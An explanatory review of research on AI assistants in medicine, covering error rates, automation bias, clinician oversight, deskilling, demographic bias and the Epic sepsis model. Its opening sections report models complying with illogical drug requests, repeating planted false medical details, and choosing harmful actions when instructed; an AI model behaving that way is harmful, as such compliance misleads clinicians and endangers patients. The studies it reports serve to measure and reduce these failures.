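*Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, a paper from Mass General Brigham, describes a test of whether five models would comply with illogical requests about drugs. Researchers first confirmed that the models could match brand-name drugs with their generic names, such as Tylenol with acetaminophen. They then made 50 illogical requests, including one for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects. The models overwhelmingly complied, even though they could identify the two names as the same drug.

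A false statement in a medical record is harder to detect because it looks like the rest of the record. Mount Sinai's announcement *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes adding one piece of false advice to real hospital discharge notes. A note about bleeding from an inflamed gullet told the patient to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The announcement reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while an account from the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

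Medical Economics (2025) reports rates from an earlier Mount Sinai study, which gave six models 300 simulated cases, each containing a made-up disease, test result or sign. Without safeguards, the highest rate at which the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail was 83%.

Scribes can copy false statements from speech into their notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors, such as omitting a patient's remark about poor hearing. One scribe carried 11 errors into the note and the other 12. Both carried over far more errors in interpreting the patient (8 and 10 out of 10) than in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10). The scribes could probably take the clinician's meaning from her own speech, but had to rely on the interpreter for the patient's.

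An assistant can leave a clinician's mistaken plan uncorrected in the same way. Reviewers in the Kenyan study rated 37 of the 115 harmful responses as major concerns. Agweyu and colleagues audited these and found that most were failures of omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes.

### The effect of safety reminders

Assistants may also follow unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai study, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, in which researchers gave 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters are available for others to use) instructions that conflicted with patient safety. When choosing between safe and potentially harmful actions, the models chose a potentially harmful one 16.6% of the time. With a brief reminder to verify the request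 or refer it to someone else, the share fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

Adding a few words of reminder to the prompt therefore prevented about two in five harmful choices, but one choice in ten was still harmful. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often an assistant would endanger a patient in a clinic, because the researchers wrote the instructions to be unsafe and the models picked from fixed options.

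The experiment produced more than 10 million answers, but they came from only 601 cases, 501 of them variants of 50 templates. The averages are therefore precise for these cases, but the reminders may not work as well in other situations.

When the researchers ran a case ten times under the same conditions, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of the sets. Some of the other sets included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tests each case only once could therefore approve a model that sometimes gives a dangerous answer to the same question.

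### Advice that does not suit the clinic

A model trained mostly on text from wealthy countries may recommend a test that a clinic in a poorer country cannot run or a drug it does not stock. The model may also apply the wrong normal range. GPT-4o flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where such readings are ordinary because the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A clinician who relied on that assessment might send a healthy patient to hospital.

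Such errors were rare at Penda. The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses (99%) followed local guidelines, and that only seven failed to suit the patient's circumstances or the available resources. Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly tailored to Kenyan primary care, but their counts offer little support for this. Only three of the 115 harmful responses were counted as this kind of error, though reviewers may have classed some recommendations of unavailable drugs as inappropriate medicines instead.

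The rate is low partly because of where the study took place. Penda's clinics have laboratories, imaging and a fairly full range of supplies, and in 78% of consultations there was no constraint in the notes that the advice needed to allow for. The same model would probably give more unusable advice in a clinic with an empty pharmacy. Clinicians at Penda told researchers that they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit, so even occasional bad suggestions can do harm beyond the consultations in which they appear.

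### Why error rates cannot be compared

The error rate depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In Asgari's study, 191 sentences were invented, or 1.47% of all sentences in the notes. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there were 42 invented sentences for every 100 notes. If no note had contained more than one, 42% of notes would have included an invented sentence.

Percentages can mislead even within one study. Asgari found nine times as many omissions as inventions, but the omission rate (3.45%) is only just over twice the invention rate (1.47%). This is because omissions were counted as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, and inventions as a share of the sentences in the notes, which are far fewer.

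| Study | What counts as an error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Invented content | 12,999 note sentences | 1.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Missing content | 49,590 transcript sentences | 3.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Invented content | 356 notes | 11.5% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Potentially harmful advice | 1,469 consultations | 7.8% |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Clinically significant error | 1,664 answers | 2.9% |

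Ranking these tools by the last column would be meaningless. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. That range is due partly to differences between models and tasks, and partly to differences in what researchers count and which denominator they use. For similar reasons, Huang and colleagues found no two studies whose results on the same outcome could be combined.

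Counting errors per item can also hide a serious mistake. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video input made errors in 46 of 2,160 medication history items, or about 2%. In one of the 46, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy. In contrast, *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, and 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

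Most of these studies measure potential harm, which is a reviewer's opinion about what could happen. Reviewers differ in how readily they see danger. In the Kenyan study, one member of a panel of about 30 raised ten of the 37 major safety concerns. Actual injury to patients is much rarer. In 67 consultations, the clinician's final notes included some or all of the harmful advice, and follow-up reviews found no patient who had suffered as a result. However, a true injury rate of about 1 in 22 could still produce no injuries among 67 patients.

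### From one answer to a clinic day

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and asks a record-search tool three questions about each would get 60 answers. At the Finnish rate of 2.9%, she would receive about 1.7 clinically significant errors a day on average. If each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one such error in a day is 83% (1 − 0.971⁶⁰).

This assumes that her questions are as hard as those in the study and that her patients' records are similar. A doctor who asked one question about each of ten patients would get about 0.3 errors a day, or one every three or four working days. Errors also probably cluster among patients with long or confusing records, which would not change the average but would mean more days with no errors and some with several. All these figures count errors shown on screen, before the doctor has had a chance to correct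 them.

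## Whether clinicians catch the errors

A common argument for the safety of AI assistants is that they only advise, so the clinician who makes the decision will stop a wrong suggestion before it reaches the patient. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and notes that the EU AI Act makes human oversight a condition of using diagnostic AI.

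The argument works only if clinicians review the advice, can tell good advice from bad, act on that judgement and keep the skill to do so. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

Good oversight also has to be selective. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 920 are good and 80 are bad.

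| Clinician | Good suggestions followed | Bad suggestions followed | Bad share of those followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 920 | 80 | 8% |
| Follows half, at random | 460 | 40 | 8% |
| Follows 90% of the good and 30% of the bad | 828 | 24 | 3% |

A clinician who follows half of the suggestions at random avoids 40 bad ones but also loses 460 good ones. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether oversight works. In the Shanghai insulin trial, for example, physicians adopted almost all of the software's recommended doses. They may have checked each dose carefully and found it sound, or hardly checked at all.

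### Whether clinicians check the advice

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are a simple test of whether doctors catch errors, because the doctor only has to read the draft and correct it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. These figures imply that only about 20 physicians took part, so the two-thirds figure is a rough estimate.

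Doctors seem to be choosier about AI drafts when the messages are real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. But a doctor can edit a draft to make it shorter and friendlier without noticing that it gives the wrong dose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. They were not clinicians, but the same could easily happen in a clinic if software lets a doctor insert its text with one click but makes her type any correction. Fatigue may matter too, since doctors opened SHAKED, the emergency department assistant, less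 often as their shifts went on.

### Whether clinicians recognise wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

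Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice in three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given planted errors named the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the affected cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

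The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The trial can't fully establish this, because it had no group without AI. In the three cases with planted errors, the physicians who received them did not get the correct advice that the other group had, so some may simply have failed to solve a case that GPT-4o would otherwise have solved for them. In the earlier Pakistani trial by Qazi's team, trained physicians without an LLM averaged only 42.6%, though the cases may have differed. Physicians with partly wrong advice may therefore still have done better on average than they would have with no AI.

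Specialists can also follow wrong advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
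|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study with more direct evidence of harm, in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified without help.

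The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A doctor could therefore be misled in much the same way by a confident colleague, so the fair comparison is between the AI's error rate and the colleague's.

Users may not know when an assistant has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students who had not yet started their hospital placements. After they used AI, accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and did not change for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that the AI had changed their answers but apparently did not know whether it had improved them.

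Health workers in the Nigerian study reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of consultations. When Abaluck and colleagues asked them at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the LLM had made errors. Having to explain each error in writing may have discouraged some reports during consultations.

### Changing how the advice appears

One possible remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. Some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. Others saw the photograph and the suggestion together, then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

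Physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports this in its account of the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The increase was largest when an LLM explained the suggestion in words, where the share of physicians whom Xu's team classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points.

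The size of that increase is very uncertain. The experiment split the physicians among eight conditions, so the 19-point figure comes from comparing groups of about 19 people. The definition of "deferential" is also loose, since it covers anyone whose correct answers all came in cases the AI got right. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and each saw about two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. At that accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would miss all of those cases about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5) and could be classed as deferential by chance.

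The low starting accuracy also weakens the study's most reassuring result, that wrong suggestions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy. The physicians started at 11.5%, so their accuracy could not fall far. It could fall much further for Dratsch's radiologists, who were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

Final accuracy was about the same whether the AI or the clinician answered first, differing by 2 percentage points (confidence interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better with the AI first). In Everett's trial, physicians who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored slightly higher than those who answered first. Clinicians could still be deferring more to the AI when they see its answer first. If an assistant is usually right, following it more often raises the average score, even though clinicians also accept more of its mistakes.

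A clinician who wants an independent check should therefore write down her own diagnosis before using the assistant and leave it out of the prompt. This takes time, so it makes more sense for puzzling or dangerous cases than for routine ones.

Warnings are another possible remedy. In a 2026 trial of 72 physicians, diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher with a warning display. Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the trial of 44 physicians, but that was a separate trial, so the two figures don't show how much of the loss a warning would undo. A warning can also make doctors suspicious of good advice, so trials of warnings should report scores separately for cases with right and wrong advice. Otherwise, a gain in one kind of case could hide a loss in the other.

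Some other measures push clinicians to follow the advice. At Penda, for example, clinicians left fewer red warnings unresolved after the coaching and rankings began. This pressure helps patients when the warning is right, but makes it harder for clinicians to trust their own judgement when it is wrong.

### Good advice that clinicians reject

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 49.4% of the outputs as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% as mostly so, a total of 91.8%. It rated 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

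Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%.

The officers did not follow 232 alerts. At least 150 of these were sound, because the panel rated only 82 of the 1,000 outputs as neutral or worse.

Partial acceptance was often a problem too. The panel judged 716 responses unjustified. Officers fully accepted 195 alerts and fully rejected 232, a total of 427, so in at least 289 of the unjustified responses they had followed part of the advice. For example, a clinician treating the market trader with the painful knee might stop the ibuprofen but not repeat the kidney test.

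Some of these officers may have had good reasons that the panel did not know about, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. The review also covered only cases in which the software raised an alarm, so it does not show how often a green tick reassured an officer about a bad plan.

Clinicians at Penda caught some harmful advice, but they were a weak safeguard. In the earlier safety study of AI Consult, some or all of the harmful advice reached the clinician's final notes in 67 of 115 cases, and clinicians kept it out of the other 48 (42%). That is higher than the 23% of red alerts, most of them sound, that officers in the trial rejected entirely, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the tool and counted differently.

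In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the LLM's recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to that of the physician who examined the same patient. Of all recommendations, 53% would have done so. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. The rates in this table are the paper's averages per patient.

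| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if it moved the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers were barely more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. The paper calls the human in the loop "far from a perfect safeguard". Health workers clearly favoured the helpful recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients, but hardly did so for laboratory tests. Many of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination. Health workers seldom acted on these, perhaps because they had already finished with the patient.

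The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. The physicians in this study had missed most cases of anaemia, so some recommendations that moved a plan away from theirs may have been good.

More training does not necessarily make clinicians better at using good advice. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the topic, people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to do so. In Bentegeac's trial, kidney specialists kept about half of their wrong answers even after GPT-5 showed them the right ones. Physicians in the NOHARM study also left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans.

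The same physicians can trust wrong AI answers and distrust correct ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI outputs by how far they would rely on them. For a model that reasons step by step, they gave the top rank to a wrong answer in 67 cases and a lower rank to a correct answer in 37. For an agentic system, which carries out a task in several stages, the figures were 49 and 5. The study counts every lower rank for a correct answer as distrust, which exaggerates the problem because a physician who ranks a correct answer second has not necessarily rejected it.

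### Whether clinicians keep their skills

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own skills through reliance on a tool. It would weaken oversight over time, because a doctor who can no longer manage without the assistant is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in Poland before and after the endoscopists began using it for other patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI exposure and 22.4% afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5), and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

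The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Such differences can matter, since patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Workloads and staffing may also have changed. The authors wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

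*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study in Norway, found no such decline. The team followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
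|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, their adjusted odds of finding a polyp were about the same as before they had used it, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Neither group clearly lost skill or kept any benefit.

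The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. The lower end of the interval for experienced doctors would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Most of the endoscopists used the AI for only about 100 examinations each, which may be too few to change their habits. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone, so their results provide little evidence about lasting effects.

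Other research suggests that AI may help doctors learn. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists. Trainees may learn what to look for by seeing the software mark hundreds of polyps, whereas experienced doctors may come to rely on it.

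Colonoscopy is also a poor guide to LLM assistants, because spotting a polyp on a screen is a very different skill from working out why a patient is breathless. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red warnings over time, which may mean they were learning. A stronger test would be to switch the assistant off for a randomly chosen group of regular users and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who had never had it.

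### What written tests leave out

Experiments with planted errors probably make clinicians' oversight look worse than it is. Researchers choose plausible errors and make them common. The tool's suggestions were wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment. Participants also had little time to learn where the tool was unreliable, whereas a doctor who uses the same assistant for months may learn, for example, that it often gets children's doses wrong.

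If an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, a doctor will see long runs of correct answers and may have stopped checking by the time a wrong one appears.

Doctors have a stronger reason to check an AI's answers when they are treating real patients. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies that found automation bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had good reason to finish quickly. Three studies that tested experts on their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias. Four others, all of which tested experts on suitable tasks, found none. Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, but no patient depended on their answers.

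*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in live care, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot by testing whether a computer could tell from their notes which consultations had used it. The computer did little better than chance, which the paper presents as evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and this kind of analysis would not reveal whether they had copied a few errors.

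Clinics have other safeguards that written tests lack. A pharmacist may question a prescription, a laboratory result may contradict the diagnosis, and a patient who gets worse may come back. Suppose a doctor misses half of an assistant's harmful errors, a pharmacist misses 60% of those, and follow-up comes too late for half of the errors they both miss. Then 15% of the errors would harm a patient (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). This holds only if the checks fail independently. If the doctor and the pharmacist both rely on the same wrong summary, they may well miss the same error.

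These safeguards are weakest where clinicians work alone. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said that having few colleagues to ask made LLMs more useful, but also made trainees more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it enough. Some rural clinics also have no pharmacist or laboratory, and their patients may live too far away to return easily.

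### What each kind of check can catch

"Human oversight" covers several different activities, and each of them catches different errors.

| Check | Can catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician reads the advice | A wrong drug or dose | A missing action; advice based on a false record |
| The clinician writes her own plan first and compares | Actions that only she or only the assistant thought of | Mistakes that both make |
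| The clinician opens the original result or document | Invented or altered facts in a summary | Errors in the original |
| A second AI model reviews the plan | Omissions and conflicts between written facts | Anything nobody wrote down |
| A pharmacist reviews the prescription | Drug interactions and unusual doses | A wrong diagnosis with a suitable drug for it |
| Someone follows up the patient | A wrong diagnosis, if the patient fails to improve | Harm that comes too quickly, or only after years |
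| Specialists audit a random sample of visits | Repeated errors, such as advice to use tests the clinic lacks | Rare errors |

An audit also comes too late for the patient whose visit contained the error, though it can protect later ones.

Suppose an AI summary wrongly lists the market trader's kidney function as normal. The advice to take ibuprofen then looks reasonable to the clinician. Writing her own plan before reading the advice does not help, because she would base it on the same summary and prescribe ibuprofen too. A second AI model that works from the summary will probably make the same mistake. The error will be found only if someone opens the laboratory report or if the pharmacist can see it.

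Adding more reviewers therefore helps little unless at least one of them uses different information. But opening every original document would take up much of the time that a summary saves. If each check takes 30 seconds, a doctor who gets 60 answers a day from a record-search tool would spend half an hour checking them. She could check only facts that would change the treatment and could cause serious harm if wrong, such as kidney function before an anti-inflammatory drug or an allergy before an antibiotic. Software can make checking easier by linking each fact to its source, as Duke's Scout does.

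A clinic can measure how well its staff oversee an assistant by giving them practice cases with a known mixture of right and wrong advice. It should count both the wrong suggestions they accept and the right ones they reject, because staff who ignored the assistant entirely would get a perfect score on the first measure.

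## Whether findings hold for other patients, clinics and software versions

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds outside the study. For an AI assistant, that means with other patients, in other clinics and with other versions of the software. The Kenyan trial, for example, tested GPT-4o in a single urban network, so a rural hospital that wants to use a newer model has to guess whether the result applies to its own patients, clinic and software.

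### When advice should differ between patients

Researchers check whether an assistant's advice differs between patient groups by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex or income. A change in the advice is medically justified if the detail affects the likely diagnosis, the effect of a treatment or what the patient can realistically do. The examples in this table are invented.

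| Detail changed | Justified difference | Unjustified difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | A pregnancy test for a young woman with pain in the lower abdomen | A longer wait for a woman with the same chest pain as a man |
| Income | A cheaper drug that works equally well | No scan, although the symptoms call for one |
| Language | An interpreter | A less thorough examination |
| Housing | A medicine that does not need a refrigerator | A psychiatric assessment with no sign of mental illness |

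*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a clear example of a justified difference. The correct starting dose of heparin, which prevents blood clots, changes if a patient weighs 100 kg instead of 50 kg.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) distinguish details that should affect emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, from those that should not. Race, language, insurance and housing should not change the urgency ranking if the symptoms are the same, but a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's call ahead sometimes should. The direction of an unjustified change in ranking also matters, because ranking a patient as less urgent can delay treatment, while ranking one as too urgent mainly takes staff away from others.

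### Experiments on sex, ethnicity and income

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models were more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also advised mental health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labelled as LGBTQIA+. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences.

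A more recent study of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found almost no differences by patients' race or sex. It tested 24 set-ups of 17 models on written cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings always differed by less than one point between patient groups, on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the first part of the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

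The choice of set-up affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the set-up, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the white male patient the high dose.

An LLM can also change its answer when nothing about the patient has changed. In the pain study, one model's pain ratings differed in 35% of pairs of runs on the same prompt. Researchers who count every changed answer as bias will therefore overestimate bias unless they first measure how often answers change by chance.

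In *EQUITRIAGE*, the same two authors did find differences by gender in triage (Young and Matthews, 2026). They swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases based on records from a Boston emergency department. The five models changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of the pairs. Some of these changes were probably random, but random changes should affect men and women about equally. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Two models treated the sexes about equally, and one slightly favoured women.

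Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% that occurred by chance. Hiding these details may work for some triage decisions, but a general assistant needs the patient's age and sex to suggest a pregnancy test or work out a child's dose.

Aljohani and colleagues added one line of background to the notes of 352 children who had visited an emergency department, and instructed the models to ignore such details. One small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its triage level in 26% of cases when the line said that the family needed an interpreter. It also did so in 19% of cases when the line said that they spoke English, so much of the effect came from adding any line at all. But the model raised the urgency more often with the interpreter line (17% of cases) than with the English line (5%).

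Further training on triage cases cut this model's rate of changed answers across all the background details from 16.0% to 5.3%. The retrained model chose a more urgent level in every case when the added line said that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. The team also reports good results on 245 outside cases in the style of a triage handbook, but the training data included 245 handbook-style cases too, so the two sets may overlap.

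Physicians' decisions also vary with irrelevant details. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with ten physicians on cases rewritten to change the patient's gender or tone. GPT-4o matched the physicians' original majority decisions 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Its score fell by 10 points when the patient described the same problem in more colourful language.

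The team then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. On these cases, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 points for a smaller DeepSeek model, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Selecting cases this way favours the physicians. Tone also matters less for an assistant that reads a clinician's notes than for one that reads patients' own messages.

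A biased assistant could still make care fairer if it were less biased than current practice and doctors followed its advice. The pain study cites research in which women in an emergency department were less likely than men with similar pain scores to receive an opioid (45% against 56%). None of these experiments tested whether an assistant would narrow that gap, because no clinician acted on the models' answers.

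### Other languages

The best models lose little accuracy outside English, but weaker ones can lose a lot. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with translations checked by two medical experts. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more digital text. Across all 14 models, accuracy was on average 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Medical models were not reliably better, so a hospital that runs a small medical model on its own computers should test it in the language its staff use.

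Bad translation can distort these tests. Correcting the machine translations moved scores up or down by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For some of the best models, that is about as large as the gap between languages.

The gap also depends on the task. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English benchmarks*, gave four models 2,892 published Brazilian cases in Portuguese and English. The models named the correct diagnosis 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points more often in English, but most showed no clear difference between the languages in planning treatment. The models did better on cases of diseases endemic to Brazil than on the other cases, which suggests that unfamiliar local diseases were not the main problem.

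Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, found that four of five models scored 0.4 to 0.9 points lower out of 18 on diagnostic cases in French than in English. OpenAI's o3, one of the two newer models, showed no gap, but its median score was the full 18 points in both languages, so the cases may have been too easy to reveal one.

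### The Epic sepsis model

A tool can also perform worse in a new hospital because the patients, equipment or working practices are different. The best-known example is a sepsis risk model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Such a model is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies of 922,754 patients and found an average of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic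 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. One is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on that order comes too late to help much. Epic's own tests may also have produced better results because they did not define sepsis by clinical criteria.

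In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong's team tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same systems. The problem was therefore partly fixable, though Wong's team did not test whether patients did better.

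Large differences between hospitals remained. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have detected fewer than 60%.

The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong's team left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the detection rate from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital that is slow to run blood tests would therefore benefit less from the same software.

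Even if a model is equally accurate everywhere, a larger share of its alerts will be false where the disease is rarer. Suppose it detects 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it produces 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones, so 31% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 develop it, there are 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are correct.

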